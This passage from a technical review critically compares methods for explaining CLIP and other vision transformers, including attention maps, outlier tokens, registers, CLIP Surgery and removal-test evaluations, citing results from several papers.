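| CLIP Surgery | 36.50 | 41.64 | 34.32 | 35.43 |

Every row uses the same CLIP weights and photographs, so the model's use of the background cannot explain the differences between rows. But a positive contrast only indicates better localization. The reversed map, made by subtracting a map from 1, beats Bi-Modal and pLRP on all four datasets even though the subtraction adds no information about CLIP.

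### The first diagnosis: pooling

In 2022, Li and colleagues initially suspected that the image encoder was causing CLIP's similarity map to highlight the background. They replaced the encoder with DINO, a model that was trained on unlabeled images and whose attention follows objects closely. The attention map improved, but the similarity map still highlighted the background.

They then examined pooling, the step that merges the patches into one vector. They froze CLIP's encoders, added a new linear projection for images and another for text, and trained only these projections on three million captioned images. The result depended on the type of pooling:

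| Pooling | Contrast | Overlap with the object (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | −13.86 | 17.90 |
| Average | −4.11 | 19.14 |
| Maximum | 16.67 | 35.45 |

Max pooling takes the highest value of each feature over all patches, so one patch on the object can determine the pooled value. Li and colleagues concluded that the other two types of pooling shift features from the object to the background, which they call semantic shift. To show this, they matched each feature to the patch whose value was closest to the pooled value. For medium-sized objects, about half of the 512 features moved between object and background.

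Locating a feature by finding the patch closest to its average value is questionable. Suppose a feature has the values 9, 1 and 2 on three patches. The average is 4, and the closest patch is the one with 2, although the patch with 9 supplied three quarters of the sum. An average has no location, so finding its closest match in the background is weak evidence of where the information came from.

The pooling experiment itself is more convincing, because only the pooling differed between runs. But the corrected map depends on the new projections, while CLIP still classifies with its original ones, which is why its recognition accuracy did not change. The map therefore shows how patches match the text under projections that CLIP does not use to compute its score.

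### The second diagnosis: attention and feed-forward layers

In 2023, Li and colleagues blamed the self-attention layers instead. They took the patch most similar to the text and found that, in most images, little of its last-layer attention went to the object. This measurement is partly circular, because the most similar patch in an ordinary CLIP map often lies in the background, and a background patch may well attend to other background patches even if the layer works perfectly.

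Their remedy, CLIP Surgery, replaces the queries and keys with the values:

softmax(s · VVᵀ) V, where s is a scaling factor

A patch now draws on patches whose values resemble its own. For example, if a dog's head has the value (2, 0), its body (1.8, 0.4) and some grass (0, 2), the dot products of the head with the three are 4, 3.6 and 0. With s = 1, the head patch's token then takes 59 percent from itself, 40 percent from the body and 1 percent from the grass. With separate queries and keys, the head patch could draw mostly on the grass.

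Li and colleagues also examined the feed-forward networks, the small networks that process each token after the attention step. They projected each module's output into the space of the text embeddings and compared it with the correct labels. The last feed-forward network's output had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the correct labels, well below the average for wrong labels in CLIP's final output. They concluded that these networks push features towards wrong labels. That conclusion is slightly too strong, since a module can lower the similarity to every label and still favour the correct one.

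CLIP Surgery therefore leaves the feed-forward networks out, but only on a side path. The main path runs as before. From a chosen layer onwards, the side path takes the main path's tokens xᵢ, applies value-value attention to them and adds up the results:

x̂ᵢ₊₁ = attention(xᵢ) + x̂ᵢ

The similarity map comes from the side path's patches. Li and colleagues tested the parts of this design on PASCAL Context with ViT-B/16:

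| Change | Contrast |
|---|---|
| None | −16.73 |
| Value-value attention, last layer only | 29.13 |
| Value-value attention in several layers, no side path | −7.73 |
| Side path with attention and feed-forward networks | 32.30 |
| Side path with feed-forward networks only | −4.28 |
| Side path with attention only | 34.32 |

The scattered bright spots needed a separate fix. Li and colleagues found very similar spots in the map for an empty text, so the spots cannot be evidence for any particular object. Their "feature surgery" subtracts what a patch has in common with all the candidate labels. Suppose a patch on a dog has similarities of 0.26, 0.20 and 0.20 to "dog", "car" and "chair", while a noisy patch has 0.27 to all three. If the labels have equal weights, subtracting each patch's average similarity leaves 0.04 for "dog" on the dog patch and 0 on the noisy patch. The map therefore depends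 on the list of labels, which becomes another setting. If the user adds "puppy", also with a similarity of 0.26 on the dog patch, the patch's score for "dog" falls to 0.03.

### Does CLIP use the background?

The ablation favours the reading that the similarity map misrepresents the model, although Li and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. CLIP discards the patches' final states, so what the patches draw from one another in the last layer affects the similarity map but cannot affect the score. Changing the last layer's attention was enough to change the contrast from −16.73 to 29.13. Much of the reversal therefore seems to arise in a computation whose result CLIP discards.

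Only an experiment on CLIP's score can show whether the model ignores the background. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal and colleagues compared CCI maps, which are made by blocking attention to clusters of patches, with automatically generated outlines of the objects. In 9.1 percent of ViT-B/16's errors on ImageNet, the map fell mainly on the background. Another 46.6 percent of the errors were confusions between similar classes, such as a chimpanzee and a siamang.

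The 9.1 percent figure is only as reliable as the CCI maps used to calculate it, and it leaves out correct answers that CLIP reached through the background. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a water ouzel, a bird that lives by streams, which CLIP recognised from the water around it. They also used an image-editing model to put objects from 33 classes into new surroundings. CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.78 percentage points on average, but hardly at all for some classes and by more than 50 percent for others. The editing may have caused part of the fall, because it could have altered the objects too.

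CLIP therefore uses the background, and does so heavily for some classes. Similarity maps are still poor evidence of this, because their average contrast is negative on every dataset tested, while the effect of changing the background varies greatly between classes.

### Outlier patches

Attention maps have a different defect, in which a few patches, often in plain areas of sky or wall, receive very large weights. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) investigated these patches in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* after an algorithm for finding objects worked well with DINO's features but badly with those of its successor, DINOv2.

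"Vision Transformers Need Registers" identifies outlier patches by the norm, or length, of each patch token's final vector. In the largest DINOv2 model, most norms were below 100, but 2.37 percent were above 150, a hand-picked cutoff. The outliers separated from the other tokens around layer 15 of 40 and appeared only after a third of the training. Only the three largest of six DINOv2 sizes had them. OpenCLIP, an open-source reproduction of CLIP, had them even at the smaller size B.

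Outlier patches closely resembled their neighbours at the input, so the model could discard their content without losing much information. Darcet and colleagues tested what the patches' tokens store by training linear probes, which are linear models that predict a property from a token. A probe identified the patch's position in 41.7 percent of cases from normal tokens and 22.8 percent from outliers. Outliers were also worse for reconstructing the patch's pixels. But when a probe had to identify the type of aircraft in a photograph from a single patch token, accuracy was 17.1 percent with a normal token and 79.1 percent with an outlier, close to the 87.3 percent achieved with the class token.

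Darcet and colleagues infer that the model reuses uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. A bright spot in the background of an attention map correctly shows that the class token gives that patch a large weight, but the patch's token no longer describes the part of the image under the spot.

It is less clear why the class token attends so strongly to outliers. A vision transformer rescales every token before computing its key, so two tokens that point in the same direction get the same key even if one is ten times as long. The outliers' length alone therefore can't explain the attention they receive. The class token may be retrieving the stored information, or the outliers may absorb surplus attention. A head's weights must sum to 1 even when no token holds useful information, and a token whose key scores highly but whose value is negligible would take up weight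 without changing the result.

Darcet and colleagues noticed that, for an example image, the outliers were visible in OpenCLIP maps made from keys and queries but not in a map made from values. This fits the second explanation. If it is typical, a patch can be the brightest spot in CLIP's attention map and contribute almost nothing. The probes do not contradict this, since they show that an outlier token contains information about the whole image but not whether the class token uses it.

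Their remedy is to train the model with registers, extra tokens that belong to no patch and that the model discards at the end. Four registers removed the outliers from DINOv2, OpenCLIP and the supervised model DeiT-III. OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy barely changed, from 59.9 to 60.1 percent.

### Moving the outliers without retraining

Retraining CLIP from scratch takes a lot of compute. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, avoided this by looking for the source of the outliers in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16. Across 1,000 images, the largest norms jumped after the feed-forward network of layer 6, and the class token's attention became concentrated right after that. Fewer than ten neurons in that network were consistently very active on outlier patches.

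Their procedure is short:

1. Find the outlier patches in a set of images, here those with a norm above 75.
2. Average each neuron's activation over these patches, and keep the ten neurons with the highest averages in the layers before the outliers appear.
3. While the model processes a new image, copy each selected neuron's highest activation to a chosen token and set its activation on all other tokens to zero.

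By intervening on selected neurons, Jiang and colleagues could choose which tokens became outliers. They could place outliers on random patches or even arrange them in the shape of a heart, while the same intervention on random neurons had little effect. This is quite convincing evidence that the selected neurons play a causal role. To clean the map, they added one token of zeros to the input, which they call a test-time register, and moved the outliers there.

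| OpenCLIP | Original | With test-time register |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy, ViT-B/16 (%) | 71.3 | 71.3 |
| ImageNet accuracy, ViT-L/14 (%) | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| Attention map: overlap with the object | 34.7 | 40.0 |
| Attention map: average precision | 79.2 | 82.1 |
| Attention map: pixels classified correctly (%) | 76.0 | 74.2 |

The map improved on two of the three localization measures and was slightly worse on the third. Object discovery on VOC 2007 hardly changed with OpenCLIP's features (30.8 and 30.9 percent), but rose from 32.2 to 53.8 percent with DINOv2's. A method that cleans up one model's features may therefore have little effect on another's.

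When Jiang and colleagues removed the outliers altogether by setting the neurons to zero everywhere, ViT-B/16's accuracy fell by about 20 percent. The outliers clearly serve some purpose, but it does not matter much which token carries them.

Jiang and colleagues also tested what happens to the patch underneath an outlier. In about 1,000 images of objects with a wrong label written on them, the label fooled OpenAI's CLIP 50.5 percent of the time. When they moved the outliers onto the patches with the writing, the label fooled the model only 7.5 percent of the time, practically the same as when they painted over the writing (7.6 percent). This suggests that when a bright outlier appears in the sky, CLIP is not using the sky there at all.

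### Which models have outliers

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) studied DINOv2 in most detail, and outliers are still associated with large models. *Beyond Semantics* (2026), a study of CLIP's internal features, describes them as a behaviour of large vision transformers. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated the 2023 experiments on more models and found that a model's size is a poor predictor of whether it has outliers. OpenCLIP-B had clear outliers, at least as many as the much larger OpenCLIP-H, while DINOv2-B had practically none.

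They also distinguished artifacts from outliers, which the earlier work had treated as the same thing. An artifact is a patch with an unusually high weight in an attention map, while an outlier is a token with an unusually high norm. The two nearly coincide in the largest DINOv2, but in DINOv2-L, some images had a dominant spot in the attention map and no matching high-norm token. A user who checks only the norms could therefore miss a misleading spot.

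Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated the probes as well. Each cell gives the result for normal tokens and then for outliers:

| Model | Error in reconstructing pixels | Correct position (%) | Correct ImageNet class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP-B | 573 / 984 | 6.8 / 8.2 | 59.2 / 69.5 |
| DeiT3-M | 801 / 1,506 | 7.5 / 7.1 | 69.2 / 79.0 |
| DINOv2-S | 383 / 522 | 28.1 / 19.2 | 55.6 / 57.0 |
| DINOv2-G | 337 / 926 | 45.5 / 7.6 | 50.0 / 68.3 |

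Baxevanakis and colleagues defined outliers as the 2 percent of tokens with the highest norms in each model, so even DINOv2-S, which has no real outliers, supplies some tokens for comparison. As expected, its two groups are almost equally good at identifying the class. In OpenCLIP-B, outliers contain less information about their pixels and more about the class than normal tokens do. They gave the exact position slightly more often than normal tokens, but their average error was larger (6.38 patches against 3.87). Baxevanakis and colleagues count OpenCLIP-B as support for the 2023 account, although its result on exact position, the measure they say they prioritise, contradicts that account.

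### What a cleaned map describes

A cleaner map may describe the altered model better than the original, or describe neither. The clearest case is CLIP Surgery, whose side path receives tokens from CLIP's layers but sends nothing back, so CLIP would produce the same score without it. The resulting map shows which patches match the text after a computation that does not affect the score. These patches may also be the ones that affect CLIP's score, but good localization cannot establish that.

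With a test-time register, the altered network produces the score. It can use different patches from the original network even though its accuracy is unchanged. The map also omits the register. If the class token gives the register a weight of 0.6 and all the patches together 0.4, the rescaled map of the patches looks the same as if they had received all of the weight.

Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, measured how much such maps leave out. They used four sizes of DINOv2 trained with registers. In the last layer, they let the class token attend only to the patches or only to the registers, and compared the result with the full output over many images. Their measure was centred kernel alignment,

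CKA(X, Y) = tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) / √(tr(XXᵀXXᵀ) · tr(YYᵀYYᵀ))

where each row of X and Y is the centred output for one image. XXᵀ contains the dot products of all pairs of images, so CKA is 1 if both versions of the model arrange the images in the same way.

For the small and base models, the patches alone reproduced the full output almost perfectly. In the two larger models they no longer matched it, and in the giant model the registers alone came closer to the full output than the patches did. In one example from the giant model, the attention map looked clean, but the vector that the class token drew from the patches had a cosine similarity of −0.009 to the layer's full attention output. The map showed how the class token's attention was distributed among the patches, but the patches had almost no effect on the output.

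Like registers, the residual connection can bypass the patches. Lappe and Giese found that in the giant DINOv2 without registers, the class token's previous state, carried over by the residual connection, dominated the final output. The last layer's attention map therefore showed only small corrections to that state. Removing registers would not be enough to make such a model's attention maps trustworthy.

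Lappe and Giese did not find this problem in the base DINOv2, which is about as large as CLIP's ViT-B/16. That is only mildly reassuring, because OpenCLIP-B has outliers and DINOv2-B has almost none. One could easily apply their test to CLIP by running the last layer with and without the register and comparing the two image embeddings. If the embeddings differ a lot, the clean patch map leaves out much of what determines the score.

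### How fine-tuning shifts attention

Many users fine-tune CLIP on their own images, which also alters its attention. Xia (2026), in *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP*, fine-tuned ViT-B/32 in 80 runs, covering every combination of two datasets (EuroSAT satellite images and pet photographs), two methods, four learning rates and five seeds. The methods were full fine-tuning, which updates the whole image encoder, and LoRA, which adds a small trainable correction to the encoder's attention layers.

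Xia measured how widely the class token spreads its attention with the entropy

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share that patch i receives. ViT-B/32 has 49 patches, so H ranges from 0 bits, when one patch gets everything, to 5.61 bits, when all get the same. To see how much of CLIP's general ability survived, Xia also tested the fine-tuned models on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, without further training. The original CLIP scores 60.22 percent on it.

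| Training data | Method | Average change in entropy (%) | Range over learning rates (%) | Accuracy on training task (%) | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | Full | −0.47 | −3.99 to +1.83 | 98.96 | 11.28 |
| EuroSAT | LoRA | +1.18 | +0.68 to +1.50 | 96.59 | 45.13 |
| Pets | Full | −2.32 | −3.63 to −1.57 | 88.94 | 8.54 |
| Pets | LoRA | −0.33 | −0.75 to +0.01 | 70.76 | 58.01 |

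The averages look small partly because they combine all layers. On the pet photographs, at the highest learning rate, entropy in the last layer, which attention maps usually show, fell by 20.29 percent with full fine-tuning and by 11.53 percent with LoRA. LoRA's low average accuracy on pets comes largely from the lowest learning rate, where it hardly learned the task. At the highest rate, it reached 91.91 percent on pets and still scored 51.91 percent on CIFAR-100.

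Models whose attention stayed broad also kept more of their general ability. Across runs, the correlation between the change in entropy and CIFAR-100 accuracy was 0.61 for EuroSAT and 0.90 for pets. Xia describes this relationship without claiming it is causal, which is sensible because a higher learning rate changes the weights more and can affect both quantities independently.

Entropy also doesn't measure where the attention goes. Attention shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on a dog, a ball and some grass have the same entropy as shares of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. A fall in entropy could mean that the model concentrates on the object, on the background or on a few outlier patches, and each has quite different implications for an attribution map.

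Xia reports that after fine-tuning on EuroSAT, attention rollout maps had an entropy of 5.593 bits with full fine-tuning and 5.605 bits with LoRA. If these figures cover the 49 patches, both are within half a percent of the maximum possible entropy, so the maps are almost uniform and most of the pattern a user sees would come from the rescaling.

The direction of the drift also depends on the encoder. Full fine-tuning on EuroSAT broadened ViT-B/16's attention, while ViT-B/32's attention barely changed or narrowed slightly in the same setting.

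## Removal tests of attention against other maps

An attention map can mislead because it ignores the value vectors and the text, and because outlier patches can take a large share of the weight. Measuring how much this matters in practice requires experiments. If attention is a good guide to which patches matter, hiding the patches with the largest weights should change the model's output more than hiding other patches.

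### The dispute over attention in language models

Researchers first argued about this for text. In *Attention Is Not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace studied recurrent networks that use attention to weight the words of a text. The weights correlated only weakly with gradients and with the change in output when a word was left out. Shuffling the weights often hardly changed the prediction, and for many texts they could construct very different weights that gave practically the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention Is Not Not Explanation* (2019) that constructing new weights separately for each text, with the rest of the model fixed, left too much freedom in choosing them. They instead trained whole models to copy the original predictions while attending to different words. They found such models, but the new weights were usually less useful than the original ones in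 a simpler network that reads each word in isolation. On some datasets, giving every word the same weight barely lowered accuracy, so attention could explain little there.

The two sets of results are compatible because trained attention weights can contain information about which words help with a task even when other weights lead to the same prediction. Neither paper settles how attention behaves in CLIP, which has many layers of attention and a different training objective.

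### Attention and gradient-based maps on CLIP

Zhao and colleagues ran deletion and insertion tests on CLIP ViT-B/16 with several explainers, including GAME and MaskCLIP. GAME combines attention weights with gradients and carries the result through the layers. MaskCLIP compares the text with the last layer's value vectors instead of its final patch tokens. As in their tests of Grad-ECLIP's settings, they tracked classification on ImageNet and image-caption retrieval on MS COCO. The last row of the table, for CCI, comes from *Concept Regions Matter*. The differences are insertion minus deletion, so higher is better.

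| Map | ImageNet, deletion | ImageNet, insertion | ImageNet, difference | COCO, finding images, difference | COCO, finding captions, difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.383 | 0.249 | −0.134 | −0.046 | −0.038 |
| Rollout | 0.408 | 0.280 | −0.128 | −0.065 | −0.052 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.268 | −0.074 | −0.069 | −0.101 |
| M2IB | 0.363 | 0.335 | −0.028 | −0.033 | 0.000 |
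| GAME | 0.336 | 0.361 | 0.025 | −0.017 | 0.012 |
| MaskCLIP | 0.285 | 0.334 | 0.049 | 0.010 | 0.038 |
| CLIP Surgery | 0.312 | 0.383 | 0.070 | −0.037 | −0.061 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 | 0.137 | 0.033 | 0.051 |
| CCI | 0.181 | 0.418 | 0.237 | 0.116 | 0.155 |

On ImageNet, raw attention and rollout rank last in the removal tests. The brightest point of the raw attention map also fell on the object in only 12 percent of images, against 89 percent for Grad-ECLIP. A random point would hit the object more often than that if objects cover more than an eighth of the image on average. The low rate is consistent with outlier patches in the background often receiving the most attention.

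A map with a negative difference can still be better than chance. Zhao and colleagues stop the tests at half of the image, so deletion always leaves at least half of the pixels visible and insertion at most half. Suppose accuracy were proportional to the share of visible pixels and reached 0.6 on the intact image. A random map would then average 0.45 for deletion and 0.15 for insertion, a difference of −0.30. Zhao and colleagues' tables have no row for a random map, so they show that attention ranks the pixels worse than Grad-ECLIP does, but not whether it ranks them better than chance.

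Attention does relatively better on MS COCO, where the raw attention map beats rollout and Grad-CAM on both tasks and CLIP Surgery on one. This is likely because a caption describes much of the picture, while a class name usually refers to one object, so ignoring the text hurts a map less when the text is a caption. The Grad-CAM results also show that using gradients does not guarantee a good map.

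Zhao and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for many of Grad-ECLIP's leads. These values overstate the certainty because the test treats the steps of a deletion or insertion curve as independent observations, although each step starts from the image left by the previous one. On ImageNet insertion, Grad-ECLIP scored 0.384 and CLIP Surgery scored 0.383, a difference that was not significant even by this test.

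The same comparison for words gave a more extreme result. Zhao and colleagues removed or restored up to five words of a caption, one at a time:

| Map of the words | Finding images, deletion | Finding images, insertion | Finding captions, deletion | Finding captions, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.284 | 0.007 | 0.492 | 0.033 |
| M2IB | 0.214 | 0.005 | 0.426 | 0.024 |
| Rollout | 0.122 | 0.105 | 0.239 | 0.207 |
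| GAME | 0.108 | 0.115 | 0.208 | 0.230 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.100 | 0.129 | 0.177 | 0.254 |

CLIP found the right image less than 1 percent of the time when given only the words that raw attention ranks highest, and 28 percent of the time when those words were removed. The ranking seems almost backwards, with the words that carry the meaning near the bottom. Rollout also uses attention weights, but it combines all layers and performs almost as well as GAME. M2IB, which does not use attention weights as scores, did nearly as badly as raw attention, so poor results on this test are not unique to attention.

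### Hiding clusters of patches inside CLIP

CCI, the explainer with the best scores in the image table, is itself a kind of removal test, since it blocks attention to one cluster of patches at a time. It sets the cluster's products of queries and keys to minus infinity before the softmax, which reduces those patches' weights to 0 and redistributes the lost weight among the other patches. If three patches have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, blocking the first changes the weights to 0, 0.6 and 0.4. This method avoids blacking out pixels, but the recorded fall combines the effect of losing the cluster with the effect of the extra weight on the other patches.

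CCI's largest gain came on MS COCO. When Agarwal and colleagues counted a search as successful if the right image was among the top five, CCI's deletion score was 0.106, against 0.267 for Grad-ECLIP. This lead is less certain than it looks. The scores for all the other explainers match those of Zhao and colleagues to within rounding, so Agarwal and colleagues probably did not measure them independently. If they reused the earlier scores, the comparison is fair only if both groups prepared the images in the same way. CCI also has an advantage in these tests because it picks regions by hiding them and measuring the effect. With CCI's maps, the test removes a whole region early, whereas with a finer map it may leave recognisable parts of the object.

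The earlier figures for how many of CLIP's errors come from the background also depend on these maps. Agarwal and colleagues outlined the foreground with GroundedSAM, a segmentation model. If the map for the wrong class overlapped more with the foreground than with the background, they asked GPT-4o whether the true and predicted classes look alike. GroundedSAM's outlines agreed well with human ones (average overlap 0.93), but they prompted it to outline all foreground objects, so an error caused by a bucket next to the animal counts as a foreground error.

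This procedure led them to question CounterAnimals, a benchmark that pairs animals with common and uncommon backgrounds. CLIP misclassified 32.1 percent of the easy images and 46.6 percent of the hard ones, a gap that the CounterAnimals paper attributes to background. But CCI traced almost the same share of errors to the background in both sets, 6.2 and 7.3 percent. Confusions between similar-looking classes were far more common.

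Their own benchmark, COVAR, changes one aspect of an image at a time. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 classified 52.2 percent of the images with new backgrounds correctly. Accuracy fell to 26.1 percent when the viewpoint changed too, and to 25.0 percent when the object shrank. Although these two accuracies are similar, the background accounted for 16.8 percent of errors after a change of viewpoint and 33.9 percent after shrinking, according to the CCI maps. Part of this difference may arise because a smaller object leaves more background for any imprecise map to highlight, and CCI's clusters are coarse.

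### Pairs of patches and words

All of these maps give each patch or word a single score. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, argue that this cannot explain CLIP properly, because the effect of a patch depends on which words are present. Their explainer, FIXLIP, hides many random sets of patches and words and fits the resulting similarities with

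ν(M) ≈ e₀ + Σᵢ eᵢ + Σᵢⱼ eᵢⱼ

where ν(M) is CLIP's similarity when only the tokens in the set M are visible. The score eᵢ counts when token i is visible, and eᵢⱼ counts only when i and j both are.

For example, take the word "dog" and a patch showing a dog. Suppose the similarity is 0.15 with both hidden, 0.18 with only the patch visible, 0.17 with only the word visible, and 0.30 with both visible. The patch alone adds 0.03 and the word alone adds 0.02, so the remaining 0.10 of the 0.15 increase comes from the pair. An ordinary map scores tokens only individually, so it must divide this 0.10 between the two.

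FIXLIP can be reduced to an ordinary map by giving each token the score eᵢ + p Σⱼ eᵢⱼ, where p is the probability that a token stays visible during sampling. With p = 0.5, the patch scores 0.08 and the word 0.07. With p = 0.7, they score 0.10 and 0.09. The user chooses p, and a higher value gives nearly complete inputs more influence.

Baniecki and colleagues tested this on pictures that combine four ImageNet photographs, paired with text that names one to four of the objects. They measured the share of the total score that was correctly placed, meaning positive between a word and its own object and negative between the word and the rest of the picture. A random map scores 0.25. The table gives the results for CLIP ViT-B/32. Shapley values are the scores from SHAP, and exCLIP is the patch-and-word method of Moeller and colleagues.

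| Explainer | 1 object | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAME | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| exCLIP | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| FIXLIP, p = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

With four objects, Grad-ECLIP is close to chance, but this does not make its map wrong. When the text names everything in the picture, a good map of the whole match should highlight all four photographs, and only a quarter of that highlighting belongs to any one word. The test therefore reveals a limit on what such a map can show. A user could make separate maps for "dog" and "frisbee", but each would explain CLIP's score for a different text.

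Pair scores can show mistakes that a heatmap does not. In one of Baniecki and colleagues' examples, the strongest link is between the word "doll" and a patch with the printed word "dollar". A heatmap would show that both mattered, but not that CLIP had connected them.

The removal tests gave a different ranking. exCLIP, which did best with several objects, did not rank the tokens well. Baniecki and colleagues say this is because it leaves out scores for single tokens and for pairs within the image or within the text. They also compared predicted and actual similarities on randomly masked inputs. The rank correlation was only about 0.5 for the explainers from other groups and much higher for FIXLIP, partly because FIXLIP is the only one fitted to masked inputs of this kind.

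The number of pairs is a practical obstacle, since an image of 196 patches and a text of 30 tokens have 25,425 pairs. CLIP encodes images and texts separately, which helps because 1,000 masked images and 1,000 masked texts yield a million similarities. Even so, Baniecki and colleagues often keep only the 72 tokens with the largest individual scores, which leaves 2,556 pairs. This could drop a token that matters only in combination with another.

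### Rollout on silicon wafers

The best results for attention come from industrial inspection. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, trained classifiers on maps of silicon wafers that show which chips passed and which failed. The classifiers sort the maps into nine classes, such as a ring of failures or a scratch. One classifier is ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer with 12 layers that classifies from the class token, as CLIP does.

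In the deletion test, Jia and colleagues set pixels to zero until none were left. They included a random map, which gives the chance level, and RISE. RISE hides random parts of the image thousands of times and averages the masks, weighting each by the model's score for that masked image.

| Map for ViT-Tiny | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| RISE | 0.093 |
| Rollout, all 12 layers | 0.221 |
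| Attention, last layer | 0.367 |
| Random | 0.480 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 0.492 |

The figure for last-layer attention is an average over three training seeds, and on the same three seeds rollout averaged 0.211.

Rollout uses attention instead of gradients, and it combines 12 layers where Grad-CAM uses one. To separate the effects of these differences, Jia and colleagues included last-layer attention, which uses attention from a single layer. They attribute the gap of 0.125 between last-layer attention and Grad-CAM to using attention instead of gradients, and the gap of 0.156 between last-layer attention and rollout to combining more layers. They conclude that both differences matter.

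The result for depth is solid within this experiment, since rollout scored between 0.188 and 0.223 across the three seeds and last-layer attention between 0.340 and 0.401. The result for the choice of attention over Grad-CAM is doubtful, because the Grad-CAM maps may have been blank. Jia and colleagues write that they applied Grad-CAM to the last layer, where, as in CLIP, the gradient at the output is zero for every patch. One of their figures shows a blank Grad-CAM map for ViT-Tiny. A blank map ranks the pixels arbitrarily, so it would score about the same as a random map even if gradients were useful for attribution. The comparison with the random map is more reliable, and last-layer attention beats it by about 0.11.

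Jia and colleagues repeated the study on MVTec AD, a set of photographs of products such as carpets and transistors, with classifiers that decide whether the product is defective. They report that the ranking reversed, but this applies to combinations of a model and an explainer:

| Model and map | Wafers, deletion | Products, deletion |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.211 | 0.770 |
| ViT-Tiny, last-layer attention | 0.367 | 0.857 |
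| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.432 | 0.509 |
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.495 | 0.413 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.525 | 0.671 |

ViT-Tiny with rollout fell from first place to below all three Grad-CAM combinations. Rollout still beat last-layer attention within ViT-Tiny, but the product study used only one seed.

Comparing different models this way is risky, because a deletion score also depends on how each model reacts to damaged images. A photograph of a faulty transistor with black holes in it probably still looks faulty, which could keep the score high for any map. Jia and colleagues report no result for a random map on the product photographs, so it is unclear whether 0.770 is better than chance. RISE reached 0.656 on the same model, so a better ranking of the pixels was possible. Rollout still had the best overlap with the marked defects, 0.244 against 0.102 to 0.141 for the Grad-CAM maps,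 so anyone judging the maps by eye might well have preferred it.

Rollout's lead on the wafers also disappeared when Jia and colleagues blurred pixels instead of setting them to zero.

### When attention is a usable guide

Attention seems to work best when an image contains only one thing for the model to recognise. A wafer map usually has one pattern, so it matters little that rollout gives the same map for every class. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (Su and Luo, 2026) also compares maps, using an ordinary ViT-B/16 classifier. Su and Luo removed patches one at a time, once from least to most important and once in the opposite order, and subtracted the second average from the first. A random map would score about 0. Their own explainer, BiCAM, combines attention with values and gradients much as Grad-ECLIP does, but keeps negative scores. AG-CAM is an earlier explainer that adds gradients to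 attention.

| Images | Rollout | AG-CAM | BiCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.269 | 0.369 | 0.382 |
| VOC 2012, two classes | 0.148 | 0.427 | 0.463 |
| COCO, two classes | 0.181 | 0.414 | 0.441 |

Rollout is clearly better than chance here. It reaches 70 percent of BiCAM's score on ImageNet, but only 32 and 41 percent on photographs with two classes of object, where a map has to change with the question. The datasets also differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive. It fits the theory, though, and counts against attention maps for CLIP, whose users can ask about anything in the picture.

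Combining layers does not reliably help. It helped on the wafers and much more in CLIP's text encoder, but rollout and raw attention are nearly tied for CLIP's image encoder on ImageNet. Results also conflict for methods that use gradients. BiCAM's removal score on VOC rose from 0.350 with one layer to 0.475 with all 12, while extra image layers made Grad-ECLIP worse. Su and Luo use eight layers because eight gave the best localization, although 12 scored slightly higher on removal.

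Rollout over all layers is therefore a reasonable first look at a classifier whose images each show one relevant object, if it beats a random map on similar images. Attention alone is a poor way to explain why CLIP matched a photograph with a particular text. Speed is no longer a reason to use it, since Zhao and colleagues needed 0.012 seconds per image for raw attention and 0.017 for Grad-ECLIP on the same graphics card. Attention is still useful as part of a method, since Grad-ECLIP's scores fell when they removed its attention-based weight.

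Most of this evidence comes from researchers with a stake in the result. The Grad-ECLIP, CCI, FIXLIP and BiCAM papers each report a comparison that their own explainer won. Jia and colleagues were testing their own hypothesis that explainers work better when they use a model's internal routing directly, a hypothesis that favours rollout on a transformer. The ranking of the newer explainers is therefore uncertain. The finding that attention improves when combined with values and gradients is more secure, because Zhao and colleagues reached it independently of Su and Luo, on different models and with different removal tests.

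## Audits of the removal tests

When Jia and colleagues blurred pixels instead of setting them to zero, rollout no longer ranked first on the silicon wafers, although the maps and the classifier stayed the same. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) had already noted in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* that different versions of the tests rank explainers differently. Yet many comparisons use a single fill value, as Su and Luo do when they set every removed patch to zero. The choice matters even more for explainers built around the tests, such as the one that *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains directly to get good deletion and insertion scores.

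### Eleven fill values

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues ran the deletion test on more than 15 explainers for a ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They repeated it with 11 fill values:

| Type | Fill values |
|---|---|
| One colour | zero; a random colour; the dataset's average; the dataset's median; the image's own average |
| Noise | uniform between 0 and 1; normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 |
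| Shuffled pixels | across the whole image; within a small area |
| Scrambled frequencies | shuffled magnitudes; shuffled phases |

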